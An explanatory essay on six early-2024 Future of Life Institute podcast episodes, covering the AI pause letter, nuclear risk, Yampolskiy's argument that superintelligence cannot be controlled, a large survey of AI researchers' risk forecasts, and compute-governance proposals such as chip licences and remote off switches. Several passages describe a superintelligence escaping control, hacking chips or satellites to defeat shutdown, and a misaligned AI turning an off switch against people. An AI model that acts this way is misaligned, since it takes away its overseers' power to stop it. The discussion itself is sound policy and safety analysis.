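# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, January to March 2024: AI Risk, Compute Governance, the EU AI Act and Deepfakes

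## The podcast and its six episodes of early 2024

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. Many people first heard of it in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months.

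FLI has also put out a podcast since at least January 2016, the date of an early episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Interview with David Wright* (2016). The series was still running in late November 2026. Its host, Gus Docker, studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker*. He introduced himself to listeners in October 2022, in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022).

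Each episode has one host and usually one guest, runs for an hour or more, and comes with timestamps so that listeners can skip around. Docker lets guests build their case and then puts the standard objections to them. For example, he asks whether laws will come too late, or whether the big AI companies want regulation because it would shut out competitors. These are good questions, and he often follows them up. But he works for an organisation that has taken a public position on most of what he asks about, so listeners hear the objections from a sympathetic interviewer.

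### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The 31,810 signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody in 2023 knew how to meet for a large language model.

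The signatories were concerned with frontier models, the most capable models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train, and did not want to stop AI research in general. They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic content, public money for safety research, and official tracking of large pools of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

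In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that the letter mainly hit OpenAI and gave everyone else time to catch up. The objection has some merit, because GPT-4 was one company's product and a ceiling at its level would not restrict rivals until they reached it. The ceiling was also vague, because the letter offered no way to tell in advance whether a model would be "more powerful" than GPT-4. Later proposals mostly address this vagueness with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

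The laboratories did not pause. A year later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) concluded in *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) that developers of the most advanced systems cared most about speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. The letter still changed what people were willing to ask for. Holly Elmore, one of the guests of early 2024, says in FLI's *Holly Elmore* that the letter led her to an approach nobody was trying, and she founded the protest group PauseAI US. In the podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that people in the AI safety community had advised FLI against publishing the letter, and that following their advice would have been a huge mistake. She demands a global pause with no end date, rather than one of six months.

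FLI has since moved closer to her position. A statement that FLI dates to September 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

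### The six episodes

The Future of Life Institute released six episodes between early January and mid-March 2024. Together they last a little over seven and a half hours.

| Date (2024) | Guest | Affiliation | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Carl Robichaud | Longview Philanthropy | How can the world reach a stable era of low nuclear risk? |
| 19 January | Flo Crivello | AI entrepreneur, founder of Lindy | Is AI a new form of life, and could anyone switch it off? |
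| 2 February | Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | What is the evidence that AI is uncontrollable? |
| 16 February | Sneha Revanur | Encode Justice | What is AI doing to social life, especially for the young? |
| 29 February | Holly Elmore | PauseAI | Should the world pause frontier AI? |
| 14 March | Katja Grace | AI Impacts | What do AI researchers themselves expect? |

Docker conducted five of these interviews. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, stood in to interview Crivello, according to *The Year of Fake* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's January newsletter.

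The guests share some vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A pause is a halt to the training of more capable frontier models. The usual worry about a pause is an overhang, in which chips, algorithms or data pile up unused and allow a sudden jump in capability once the pause ends. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, limiting or allocating the chips and computing power it needs.

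### What FLI covered elsewhere

None of the six episodes was devoted to the EU AI Act or to deepfakes, although both issues were developing quickly and FLI was campaigning on both. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that falsely shows a real person doing or saying something. The podcast's deepfake episode, with Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women, came out on 24 May 2024. The podcast had discussed the AI Act earlier, in *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, released on 17 November 2023.

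Brakel was FLI's director of policy, so the host was interviewing a colleague. They recorded the episode during the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act. They spent about twelve minutes of the nearly two-hour conversation on the law. Brakel explained that the draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as government social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure counted as high-risk, so a company had to document its data, show what it had done about bias and explain how it would limit the dangers. Most other uses carried few duties or none, though companies had to label AI-generated content.

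Brakel said that sorting by use is a problem for a system like GPT-4, which has no single use. He gave the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot for patients on top of GPT-4. Under the original approach, the hospital would have been responsible for everything the chatbot produced, without any real means of understanding the underlying model. FLI had therefore pressed for duties on the developers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. By November 2023 the draft had moved in that direction.

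Brakel criticized parts of the result. He thought too few systems would need an independent audit, and he called it a mistake that a European company could export a system to, say, Uganda without following any of the rules. He defended the exemption for military AI because he thought EU governments would otherwise never have agreed on a text. He blamed many of the delays and complications on lobbying by large American companies, which may well be right, though he was also lobbying on the law himself.

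In the first quarter of 2024, FLI reported its campaign and policy news mainly in its monthly newsletter, which had a little over 40,000 subscribers, and the podcast covered almost none of it. Much of the January issue was about deepfakes, after calls imitating Joe Biden reached voters in New Hampshire and fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread across social media. The February issue, *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, announced the campaign to ban deepfakes, reported that all 27 EU governments had endorsed the AI Act, and summarised a new report on compute governance. The March issue covered the European Parliament's vote for the Act.

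### Robichaud on nuclear war

Robichaud was the only one of the six guests whose subject was not AI. He co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy and previously spent more than a decade making grants in nuclear security at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Future of Life Institute's *Carl Robichaud on Preventing Nuclear War* (2024) divides his conversation with Docker into fourteen topics, starting with a new nuclear arms race. Later topics include the influence of individual leaders and ideologies, North Korea, time pressure in launch decisions, why states built so many warheads, whether containment has worked, which coordination mechanisms exist, and how to reach a stable era of low risk. Robichaud discussed several of the same questions with Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons* (2024), released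 four weeks later.

Robichaud starts from the problem that there is only one history to look at. Some people credit nuclear weapons for eighty years without a war between great powers, while others see a string of near-disasters and credit luck. He therefore asks what to expect on average, counting the outcomes that did not happen. A nuclear exchange in the early 1960s would have killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the first couple of days, not counting deaths from fires, radiation or nuclear winter. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear use during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two, which Robichaud finds plausible. Greenberg points out that even a 5% chance of 300 million deaths comes to 15 million expected deaths. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki directly killed roughly 130,000 to 230,000 people, so measured against that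 expectation, the world has been extremely lucky.

One objection is that nuclear weapons might also have prevented a third world war. Robichaud takes this seriously but thinks the premise is very uncertain, since both sides were exhausted after 1945 and each expected its own system to win in the end. The expected-value argument doesn't settle that dispute, but it does show that the absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that the risk was small.

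Much of the risk comes from how little time leaders have. In the 2022 episode, Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, described a US national security adviser who, decades ago, had three minutes to work out what a warning meant before taking it to the president, who then had four. Reiner thinks the time has shrunk since. Leaders have to hurry because a first strike might kill the people who can order retaliation or destroy the weapons they would use. A government that fears this has to be ready to fire on a warning, even though warnings are sometimes wrong.

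Robichaud's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five incoming American warheads on 26 September 1983. Petrov thought the new warning system was unreliable and, against protocol, did not report the alarm to his superiors. The system had picked up light reflecting off clouds. Robichaud does not claim to know how likely war would have been if Petrov had followed protocol. The Future of Life Institute's January newsletter described a similar false alarm from 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. President Yeltsin had about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and the rocket fell into the sea before the time ran out. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew.

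An arms race makes all this worse. Reiner described this as a security dilemma, in which each state does what seems to make it safer, its rivals respond, and everyone ends up less safe. For instance, Russia wants an autonomous nuclear torpedo because it feels technologically behind. The United States then takes steps to remove the threat, and Russia may be worse off than before.

Robichaud is more cheerful about containment. Around two dozen countries seriously pursued nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them, which he calls surprising on Clearer Thinking. Most technologies from the 1940s have spread nearly everywhere. Uranium is common, many countries have reactors and trained scientists, and once someone has shown that a bomb works, building another is largely an engineering problem. He attributes much of this restraint to alliances. The United States offered to protect its allies in NATO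 and the Pacific if they didn't build their own bombs, and the Soviet Union pressured Eastern Bloc countries not to build them either. When India, which belonged to neither camp, tested a device in the 1970s, the alarmed superpowers and many other countries tightened the rules and export controls.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states would mean more peace, since nobody invades a country that can destroy them. Robichaud grants that leaders grow more cautious when annihilation is possible. But he says each new nuclear state has to build a system that fires only on a valid order and that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike, which is hard to do. Every new state also adds rivalries in which someone can make a mistake.

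Direct communication gives limited help with some of those mistakes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Reiner told the Future of Life Institute that such lines connect only two countries, so the leaders of several nuclear states have no secure way to talk together in a crisis. Reiner also said that China sometimes does not answer.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

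The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the legal centre of the system that Robichaud describes. Almost every state belongs to it, and its members fall into two classes. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them. They must also negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though none of them has yet disarmed. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert material from civilian plants. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can share it promise to do so. Of the other four of the nine nuclear states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in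 2003.

Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that she aspires to a pause on AI modeled on this treaty. She said the nuclear powers enforce it, which is roughly right. The treaty gives the agency the job of inspection, but the agency reports violators to the UN Security Council, where the same five states hold vetoes. She also suspects that the treaty's enforcement is too light for AI, because AI development would be harder to detect.

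The analogy is also imperfect because the treaty let states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, at least for the time being, while a pause on frontier AI would first restrict the companies and countries that are ahead. And if Robichaud is right about alliances, many states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons partly because a nuclear power had promised to defend them. An AI treaty would need to offer something in place of that promise. The natural candidate is access to safe civilian AI, much as the nuclear treaty offered access to civilian reactors, but it is hard to say whether a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would think that was enough.

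## Arguments and survey evidence that advanced AI is dangerous

A treaty that held back frontier AI would require large sacrifices, which would be justified only if advanced AI is very dangerous. Two of the six guests directly addressed whether it is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, believes that people will never be able to control superintelligence and that he can prove it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed thousands of AI researchers about what they expect.

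### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy made his case on the podcast in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), and again in February 2024 in its *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024). (A Shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that some AI researchers use as an image of what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner.) In the 2024 episode, he and Docker spent about eight minutes on the evidence that AI is uncontrollable and another six on whether anyone can verify AI systems. His argument, which his papers give in more detail, has three premises.

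The first is that nobody can fully explain what an advanced AI system does. A large language model produces each answer by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers. A complete account of one answer would include too many of them for anyone to follow, and an account short enough to follow would leave out details that might matter. So no explanation of a complicated enough decision can be both completely accurate and easy to understand.

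The second premise is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. Yampolskiy argues for this in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and *On Controllability of AI* (2020). In his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists.

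This proof shows at most that people can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions in every field. Predicting some of them is much easier, and wouldn't make a person as smart as the superintelligence. A weak chess player can't foresee most of a top engine's moves, but can foresee that it will take an undefended queen, and can be almost certain that it will win. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He allows that statistical predictions can beat chance, and he notes the odd combination of unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes. However, the chess player knows the engine's goal. Predicting that a superintelligence would achieve its goals would be no comfort if nobody knew what they were. The important question is therefore whether people can find out or choose an AI system's goals, which the proof doesn't address.

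The third premise is that nobody can completely verify that software does what it should. The person or program checking it could also be faulty and would need to be checked too, and so on without end. Software that learns is even harder to verify, because it picks up new behaviour and acts in situations that its makers never tested. Yampolskiy concludes in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that more computing power can raise the probability that a program is free of errors, but never to certainty.

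### From "no guarantee" to "no control"

All three premises concern perfect explanation, prediction or verification. Nobody can perfectly explain, predict or verify an airliner either, yet airliners are very safe. In the verification paper, Yampolskiy infers only that AI is "potentially unsafe", which is true of almost any machine. To conclude that AI is "uncontrollable", he also needs the premise that nearly perfect safety is not good enough for superintelligence.

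In September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, and called the goal a "perpetual safety machine". When an airliner crashes, investigators find the fault and the industry fixes it. If a superintelligence escaped control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix anything, so the controls would have to work forever without a single failure.

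Yampolskiy's argument holds if the annual risk stays constant, but not if it falls quickly enough. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and over a long enough period it falls to almost nothing. But if researchers halve the risk each year, the risks add up to at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, or 2%. Humanity would then have at least a 98% chance of never suffering the failure, even though every year would carry some risk.

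The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't make disaster inevitable. The outcome depends on whether safety improves faster than AI becomes more dangerous, and an impossibility proof can't settle that. But this doesn't show that anyone will manage to halve the risk every year. Yampolskiy fairly complains that experts tend to answer him with a hope instead of a safety plan, saying they could solve the problem with more money, more time and a smarter team.

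A mathematical result from November 2026 gives some support to both sides. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day and found every step valid. Nobody can read it in any normal sense. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

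Yampolskiy's first premise looks pretty good in light of this, because an AI system helped produce something that people cannot follow. But people can still trust the result, because a proof checker can verify it. The checker is far simpler than the model, and the mathematicians didn't need to understand or predict Claude to use it. This is the best reason to doubt that control requires full understanding.

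This kind of checking requires an exact statement of what has to be proved. Mathematicians can provide one, although experts still have to make sure that the theorem in the computer code is the one they meant, as Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). Nobody knows how to write "this plan will not hurt anyone" with similar precision. Checking is therefore most useful for mathematics and some software, and least useful for an AI system that acts freely in the world, which is the kind Yampolskiy worries about most. He has shown that certainty is out of reach, but his stronger conclusion, that control is impossible, is still a judgement about how well people will do without certainty.

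### The survey of AI researchers

Grace appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2024, in the episode *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues had run the survey in October 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a fuller journal version in October 2025.

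The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal). They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group answered at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50.

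In one part of the survey, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, building a website that takes payments, or writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw four tasks, so each task got around 250 estimates. For each task, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curves, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

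Respondents also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than AGI. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. This gap is very strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. It may matter that the people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering.

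Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates. The team asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the probability at each. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, so it's best to treat it as a rough figure.

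### The answers about extinction

The team asked about extremely bad outcomes in four ways. Everyone answered the first question in the table below, and each person also received one of the other three.

| Question | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| Will the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence be extremely bad, for example human extinction? | 38% |
| Will AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 47% |
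| Will an inability to control advanced AI cause the same? | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years? | 41% |

These percentages don't mean that between 38% and 51% of researchers expect extinction. On the first question, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A 5% chance is still a lot, because if the outcome were extinction, the arithmetic Greenberg used for nuclear war would give about 400 million expected deaths.

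More people gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control (the third row) than to extinction from AI in general. This is odd because loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is only four points, so some of it is probably noise. But mentioning a specific cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

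Most respondents' views on whether AI can be explained were close to Yampolskiy's, at least for the near future. 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. But respondents were much less pessimistic than Yampolskiy overall. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligence, while the typical respondent put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%.

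The respondents did not clearly favour a slowdown either. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster. Campaigners for a pause can therefore cite the survey as evidence that AI is dangerous, but not as support for a pause. The respondents agreed much more about research, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

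### How far to trust the survey

Most people invited to take the survey didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. However, the emails linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the team, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

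The team also used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But seniority hardly changed the answers. Among authors with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with strong existing worries about AI are unlikely to have dominated the sample.

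These checks can't rule out a difference in opinion between people who answered and people who didn't, but the difference would have to be very large to overturn the main result. If people who didn't answer were only half as likely as those who did to give extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, the lowest figure, 38%, would fall to about 22% across the whole group.

A more serious doubt is whether AI researchers can forecast AI at all. Knowing how to build something is different from knowing when others will build it or what effects it will have. Grace and colleagues concede this, and they count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the survey's forecasts. They reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good, and that researchers know the technology better than almost anyone. Averaging helps when errors cancel out, but not when the whole field makes the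 same mistake, as a field with no experience of human extinction easily could.

Other forecasters have given lower estimates. The journal version cites a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among experts on AI and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. It's hard to say whose estimates deserve more trust, since nobody has a record of predicting this kind of event.

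### The forecasts so far

The timeline forecasts are easier to check. The hardest mathematical task in the survey was solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years, by 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026.

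This proof doesn't strictly satisfy the survey's definition, which required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, the forecast is clearly doing badly. Two months earlier, OpenAI had also released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

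The respondents expected AI to manage a related task in 2045, proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. This definition is also demanding, since AI would have to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and do so routinely and on its own. Solving two Millennium Prize problems in one autumn doesn't show that AI can do all of this, but it makes 2045 look far too late.

The 2022 survey had a similar problem with easier tasks. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that ChatGPT reached several milestones within months that researchers had put five years away, and that AI had clearly reached at least one of them before the survey came out. This is partly because the team kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. But respondents who gave a future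 date for something AI had already done were not following the field very closely.

These examples aren't a fair test of the forecasts for all 39 tasks, because people notice the surprises. They are also weak evidence about physical work, such as wiring a new house, which the respondents expected in 2040. It would therefore be a mistake to bring the 2047 date forward by 24 years. Still, the forecasts that have clearly been wrong gave dates that were too late.

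Flo Crivello expected faster progress. In late 2023, before his FLI episode came out, he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution (*Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*) that AGI would more likely than not arrive in two to eight years, or between late 2025 and late 2031. He thought that GPT-4 already contained the most important part of AGI and that the rest was engineering.

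Labenz objected that GPT-4 couldn't even play tic-tac-toe. Crivello answered that this didn't matter, because by AGI he meant an AI system that can repeatedly improve itself. It would only have to be a good enough programmer, chip designer or AI researcher to make some difference to its own abilities. This is a much lower bar than doing every human task, so his dates and the survey's conflict less than they seem to. The survey's median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for rapid, self-reinforcing progress was broadly correct.

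The low bar also makes Crivello's forecast hard to score. A model that helps its developers write better training code arguably meets his definition already. But he cared about self-improvement because he expected it to lead to superintelligence, and he allowed up to 30 years for that. Other forecasters have moved closer to his view. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus dropped from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025.

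## Limiting AI through chips and computing power

If AGI might be only a few years away, a government that wants to slow it down needs a method that works quickly. The most popular candidate is controlling the supply of computer chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines this idea at length, and the Future of Life Institute featured the report in its February 2024 newsletter.

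### Why chips are easier to control than software

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes or steals them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips much easier to govern.

Large collections of chips are detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. In 2023, only around 140 data centres worldwide were in the same size class as Microsoft's Iowa site, which is the type used for GPT-4. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast they run. Finally, very few companies are involved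 in making them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's best AI chips. The American company Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

Controls on high-end AI chips for data centres could leave ordinary computing unaffected, because these made up only about one in 400,000 chips in 2022.

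Most industries face rules about how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues argue that AI is different because running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. Once thieves have stolen a dangerous model, or its developer has released it, nobody can find all the copies, so training is the last stage at which a government could reliably notice what is happening.

Governments could keep a register of chips, or make cloud companies report very large customers. They could also set up a compute reserve, which would buy most of the best chips at the market price and control how quickly it released them. For example, the reserve might give buyers half of what they ordered, hold back the rest, and review the evidence on safety six months later.

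Other controls would sit inside the chips. Manufacturers could let each chip communicate quickly with only a limited number of others, which would make it hard to build a cluster big enough for frontier training. A chip could also carry a digital licence that a regulator has to keep renewing, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence ran out. Or several parties could each hold a key to very large training runs, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

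Heim, Anderljung and colleagues also worry about abuse. Their summary of the report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, calls compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Records of who is computing what might expose private information or trade secrets. Officials who decide who gets compute could reward their friends, and big companies could lobby for rules that mostly hurt their rivals. Several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy.

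Their main safeguards are to cover only industrial-scale computing, collect as little information as possible, and let courts and independent inspectors check the regulator. These would help, but the most effective controls are also the easiest to abuse. A register of chips gives a government little power but stops nobody by itself, while a remote switch could stop a reckless developer or a political opponent equally well.

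### Compute thresholds

A regulator also has to decide which models to cover. The usual answer is a compute threshold, and a developer can estimate a language model's training compute with a short formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) still uses this rule, with an added term for operations that the parameter count misses.

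Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, which triggers extra duties, but only about a third of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

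The order required developers above the threshold to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Only rich companies could afford to reach the threshold. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but their assumptions about chip speed and rental prices imply about $500 million. For models trained on biological sequences, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed even less compute than that, so a small specialised model can be very capable.

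Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed threshold. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 0.9 × 10^25 after two. The second model would fall below the EU threshold but be just as dangerous as the original.

How much this matters depends on the source of the danger. A threshold can work for a long time if the danger comes from whichever model is the most capable in the world, because the leading developers keep using more compute. But if it comes from a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, more and more people will reach that ability while staying below the threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, though it will then cover more harmless models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can lower it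 without the full Parliament's approval.

Thresholds have two other gaps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that existing thresholds ignore the compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions or carries out tasks.

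### Crivello's off switch

Crivello was pleasantly surprised by the executive order, but he expected researchers to find loopholes in any limit based on FLOP. He also thought that reports from companies would never make superintelligence safe. On The Cognitive Revolution, he told Labenz what he wanted instead. That conversation became the Future of Life Institute's *Special* of January 2024.

Crivello argued that a government with power over any one of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could halt the production of advanced chips, or require a shutdown device in every new data-centre chip. He suggested something similar to a GPS receiver, which costs about a dollar and picks up signals from space. If an AI system went rogue, a central authority would broadcast a signal and all the chips would stop at once, without staff at each data centre having to shut them down. Laptops and phones would keep working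 because they don't contain these chips. Crivello admitted that consumer devices would eventually become just as powerful, so the switch would provide only a few more years for safety research.

He knew of little research on how to build this, and said that a superintelligence might hack the chips or the satellites first. A simpler problem is that a chip that stops only when it receives a signal will keep running if someone shields it. The licences that Sastry and colleagues describe avoid this, because the chip stops unless it keeps getting permission. But a fault or an attack at the licensing authority could shut down computers that people depend on. Sastry and colleagues also consider that a misaligned AI system might use the off switch against people.

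Crivello would ideally automate the decision to shut down data centres, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with nuclear retaliation. An automatic system would have no person to question a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Still, mistakenly turning off data centres would be far less harmful than mistakenly launching missiles, so accepting more false alarms would be reasonable.

Labenz asked why governments shouldn't regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. Crivello replied that that approach makes sense for a fork but not for enriched uranium, which no government would sell freely on the condition that buyers didn't make bombs. He added that thousands of start-ups build applications, while only a few companies make the chips.

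AI companies may want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Crivello, a libertarian who saw regulation used this way while working at Uber, expected governments to get 90% of AI regulation wrong. He thought it was worth it anyway, because the alternative might be human extinction. He added that OpenAI's founders were worried about AI from the first day, when they had no industry to protect. That is decent evidence that they were sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that only their own company can afford to follow.

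### Elmore's case for a pause

Crivello's switch is for an emergency that has already started, whereas Elmore wants a pause long before that. She told the Future of Life Institute that the pause would be global and indefinite, but would cover only models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Safety research and most narrow AI could continue. Companies would have to show that a new model was safe before building it, and the public wouldn't have to give them a list of conditions for restarting.

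She usually gives compute governance as an example of how to enforce this. Chips are to AI roughly what nuclear material is to bombs, and restricting them would limit the size of models, at least until algorithms improved. But she cares about the outcome and is open to other methods.

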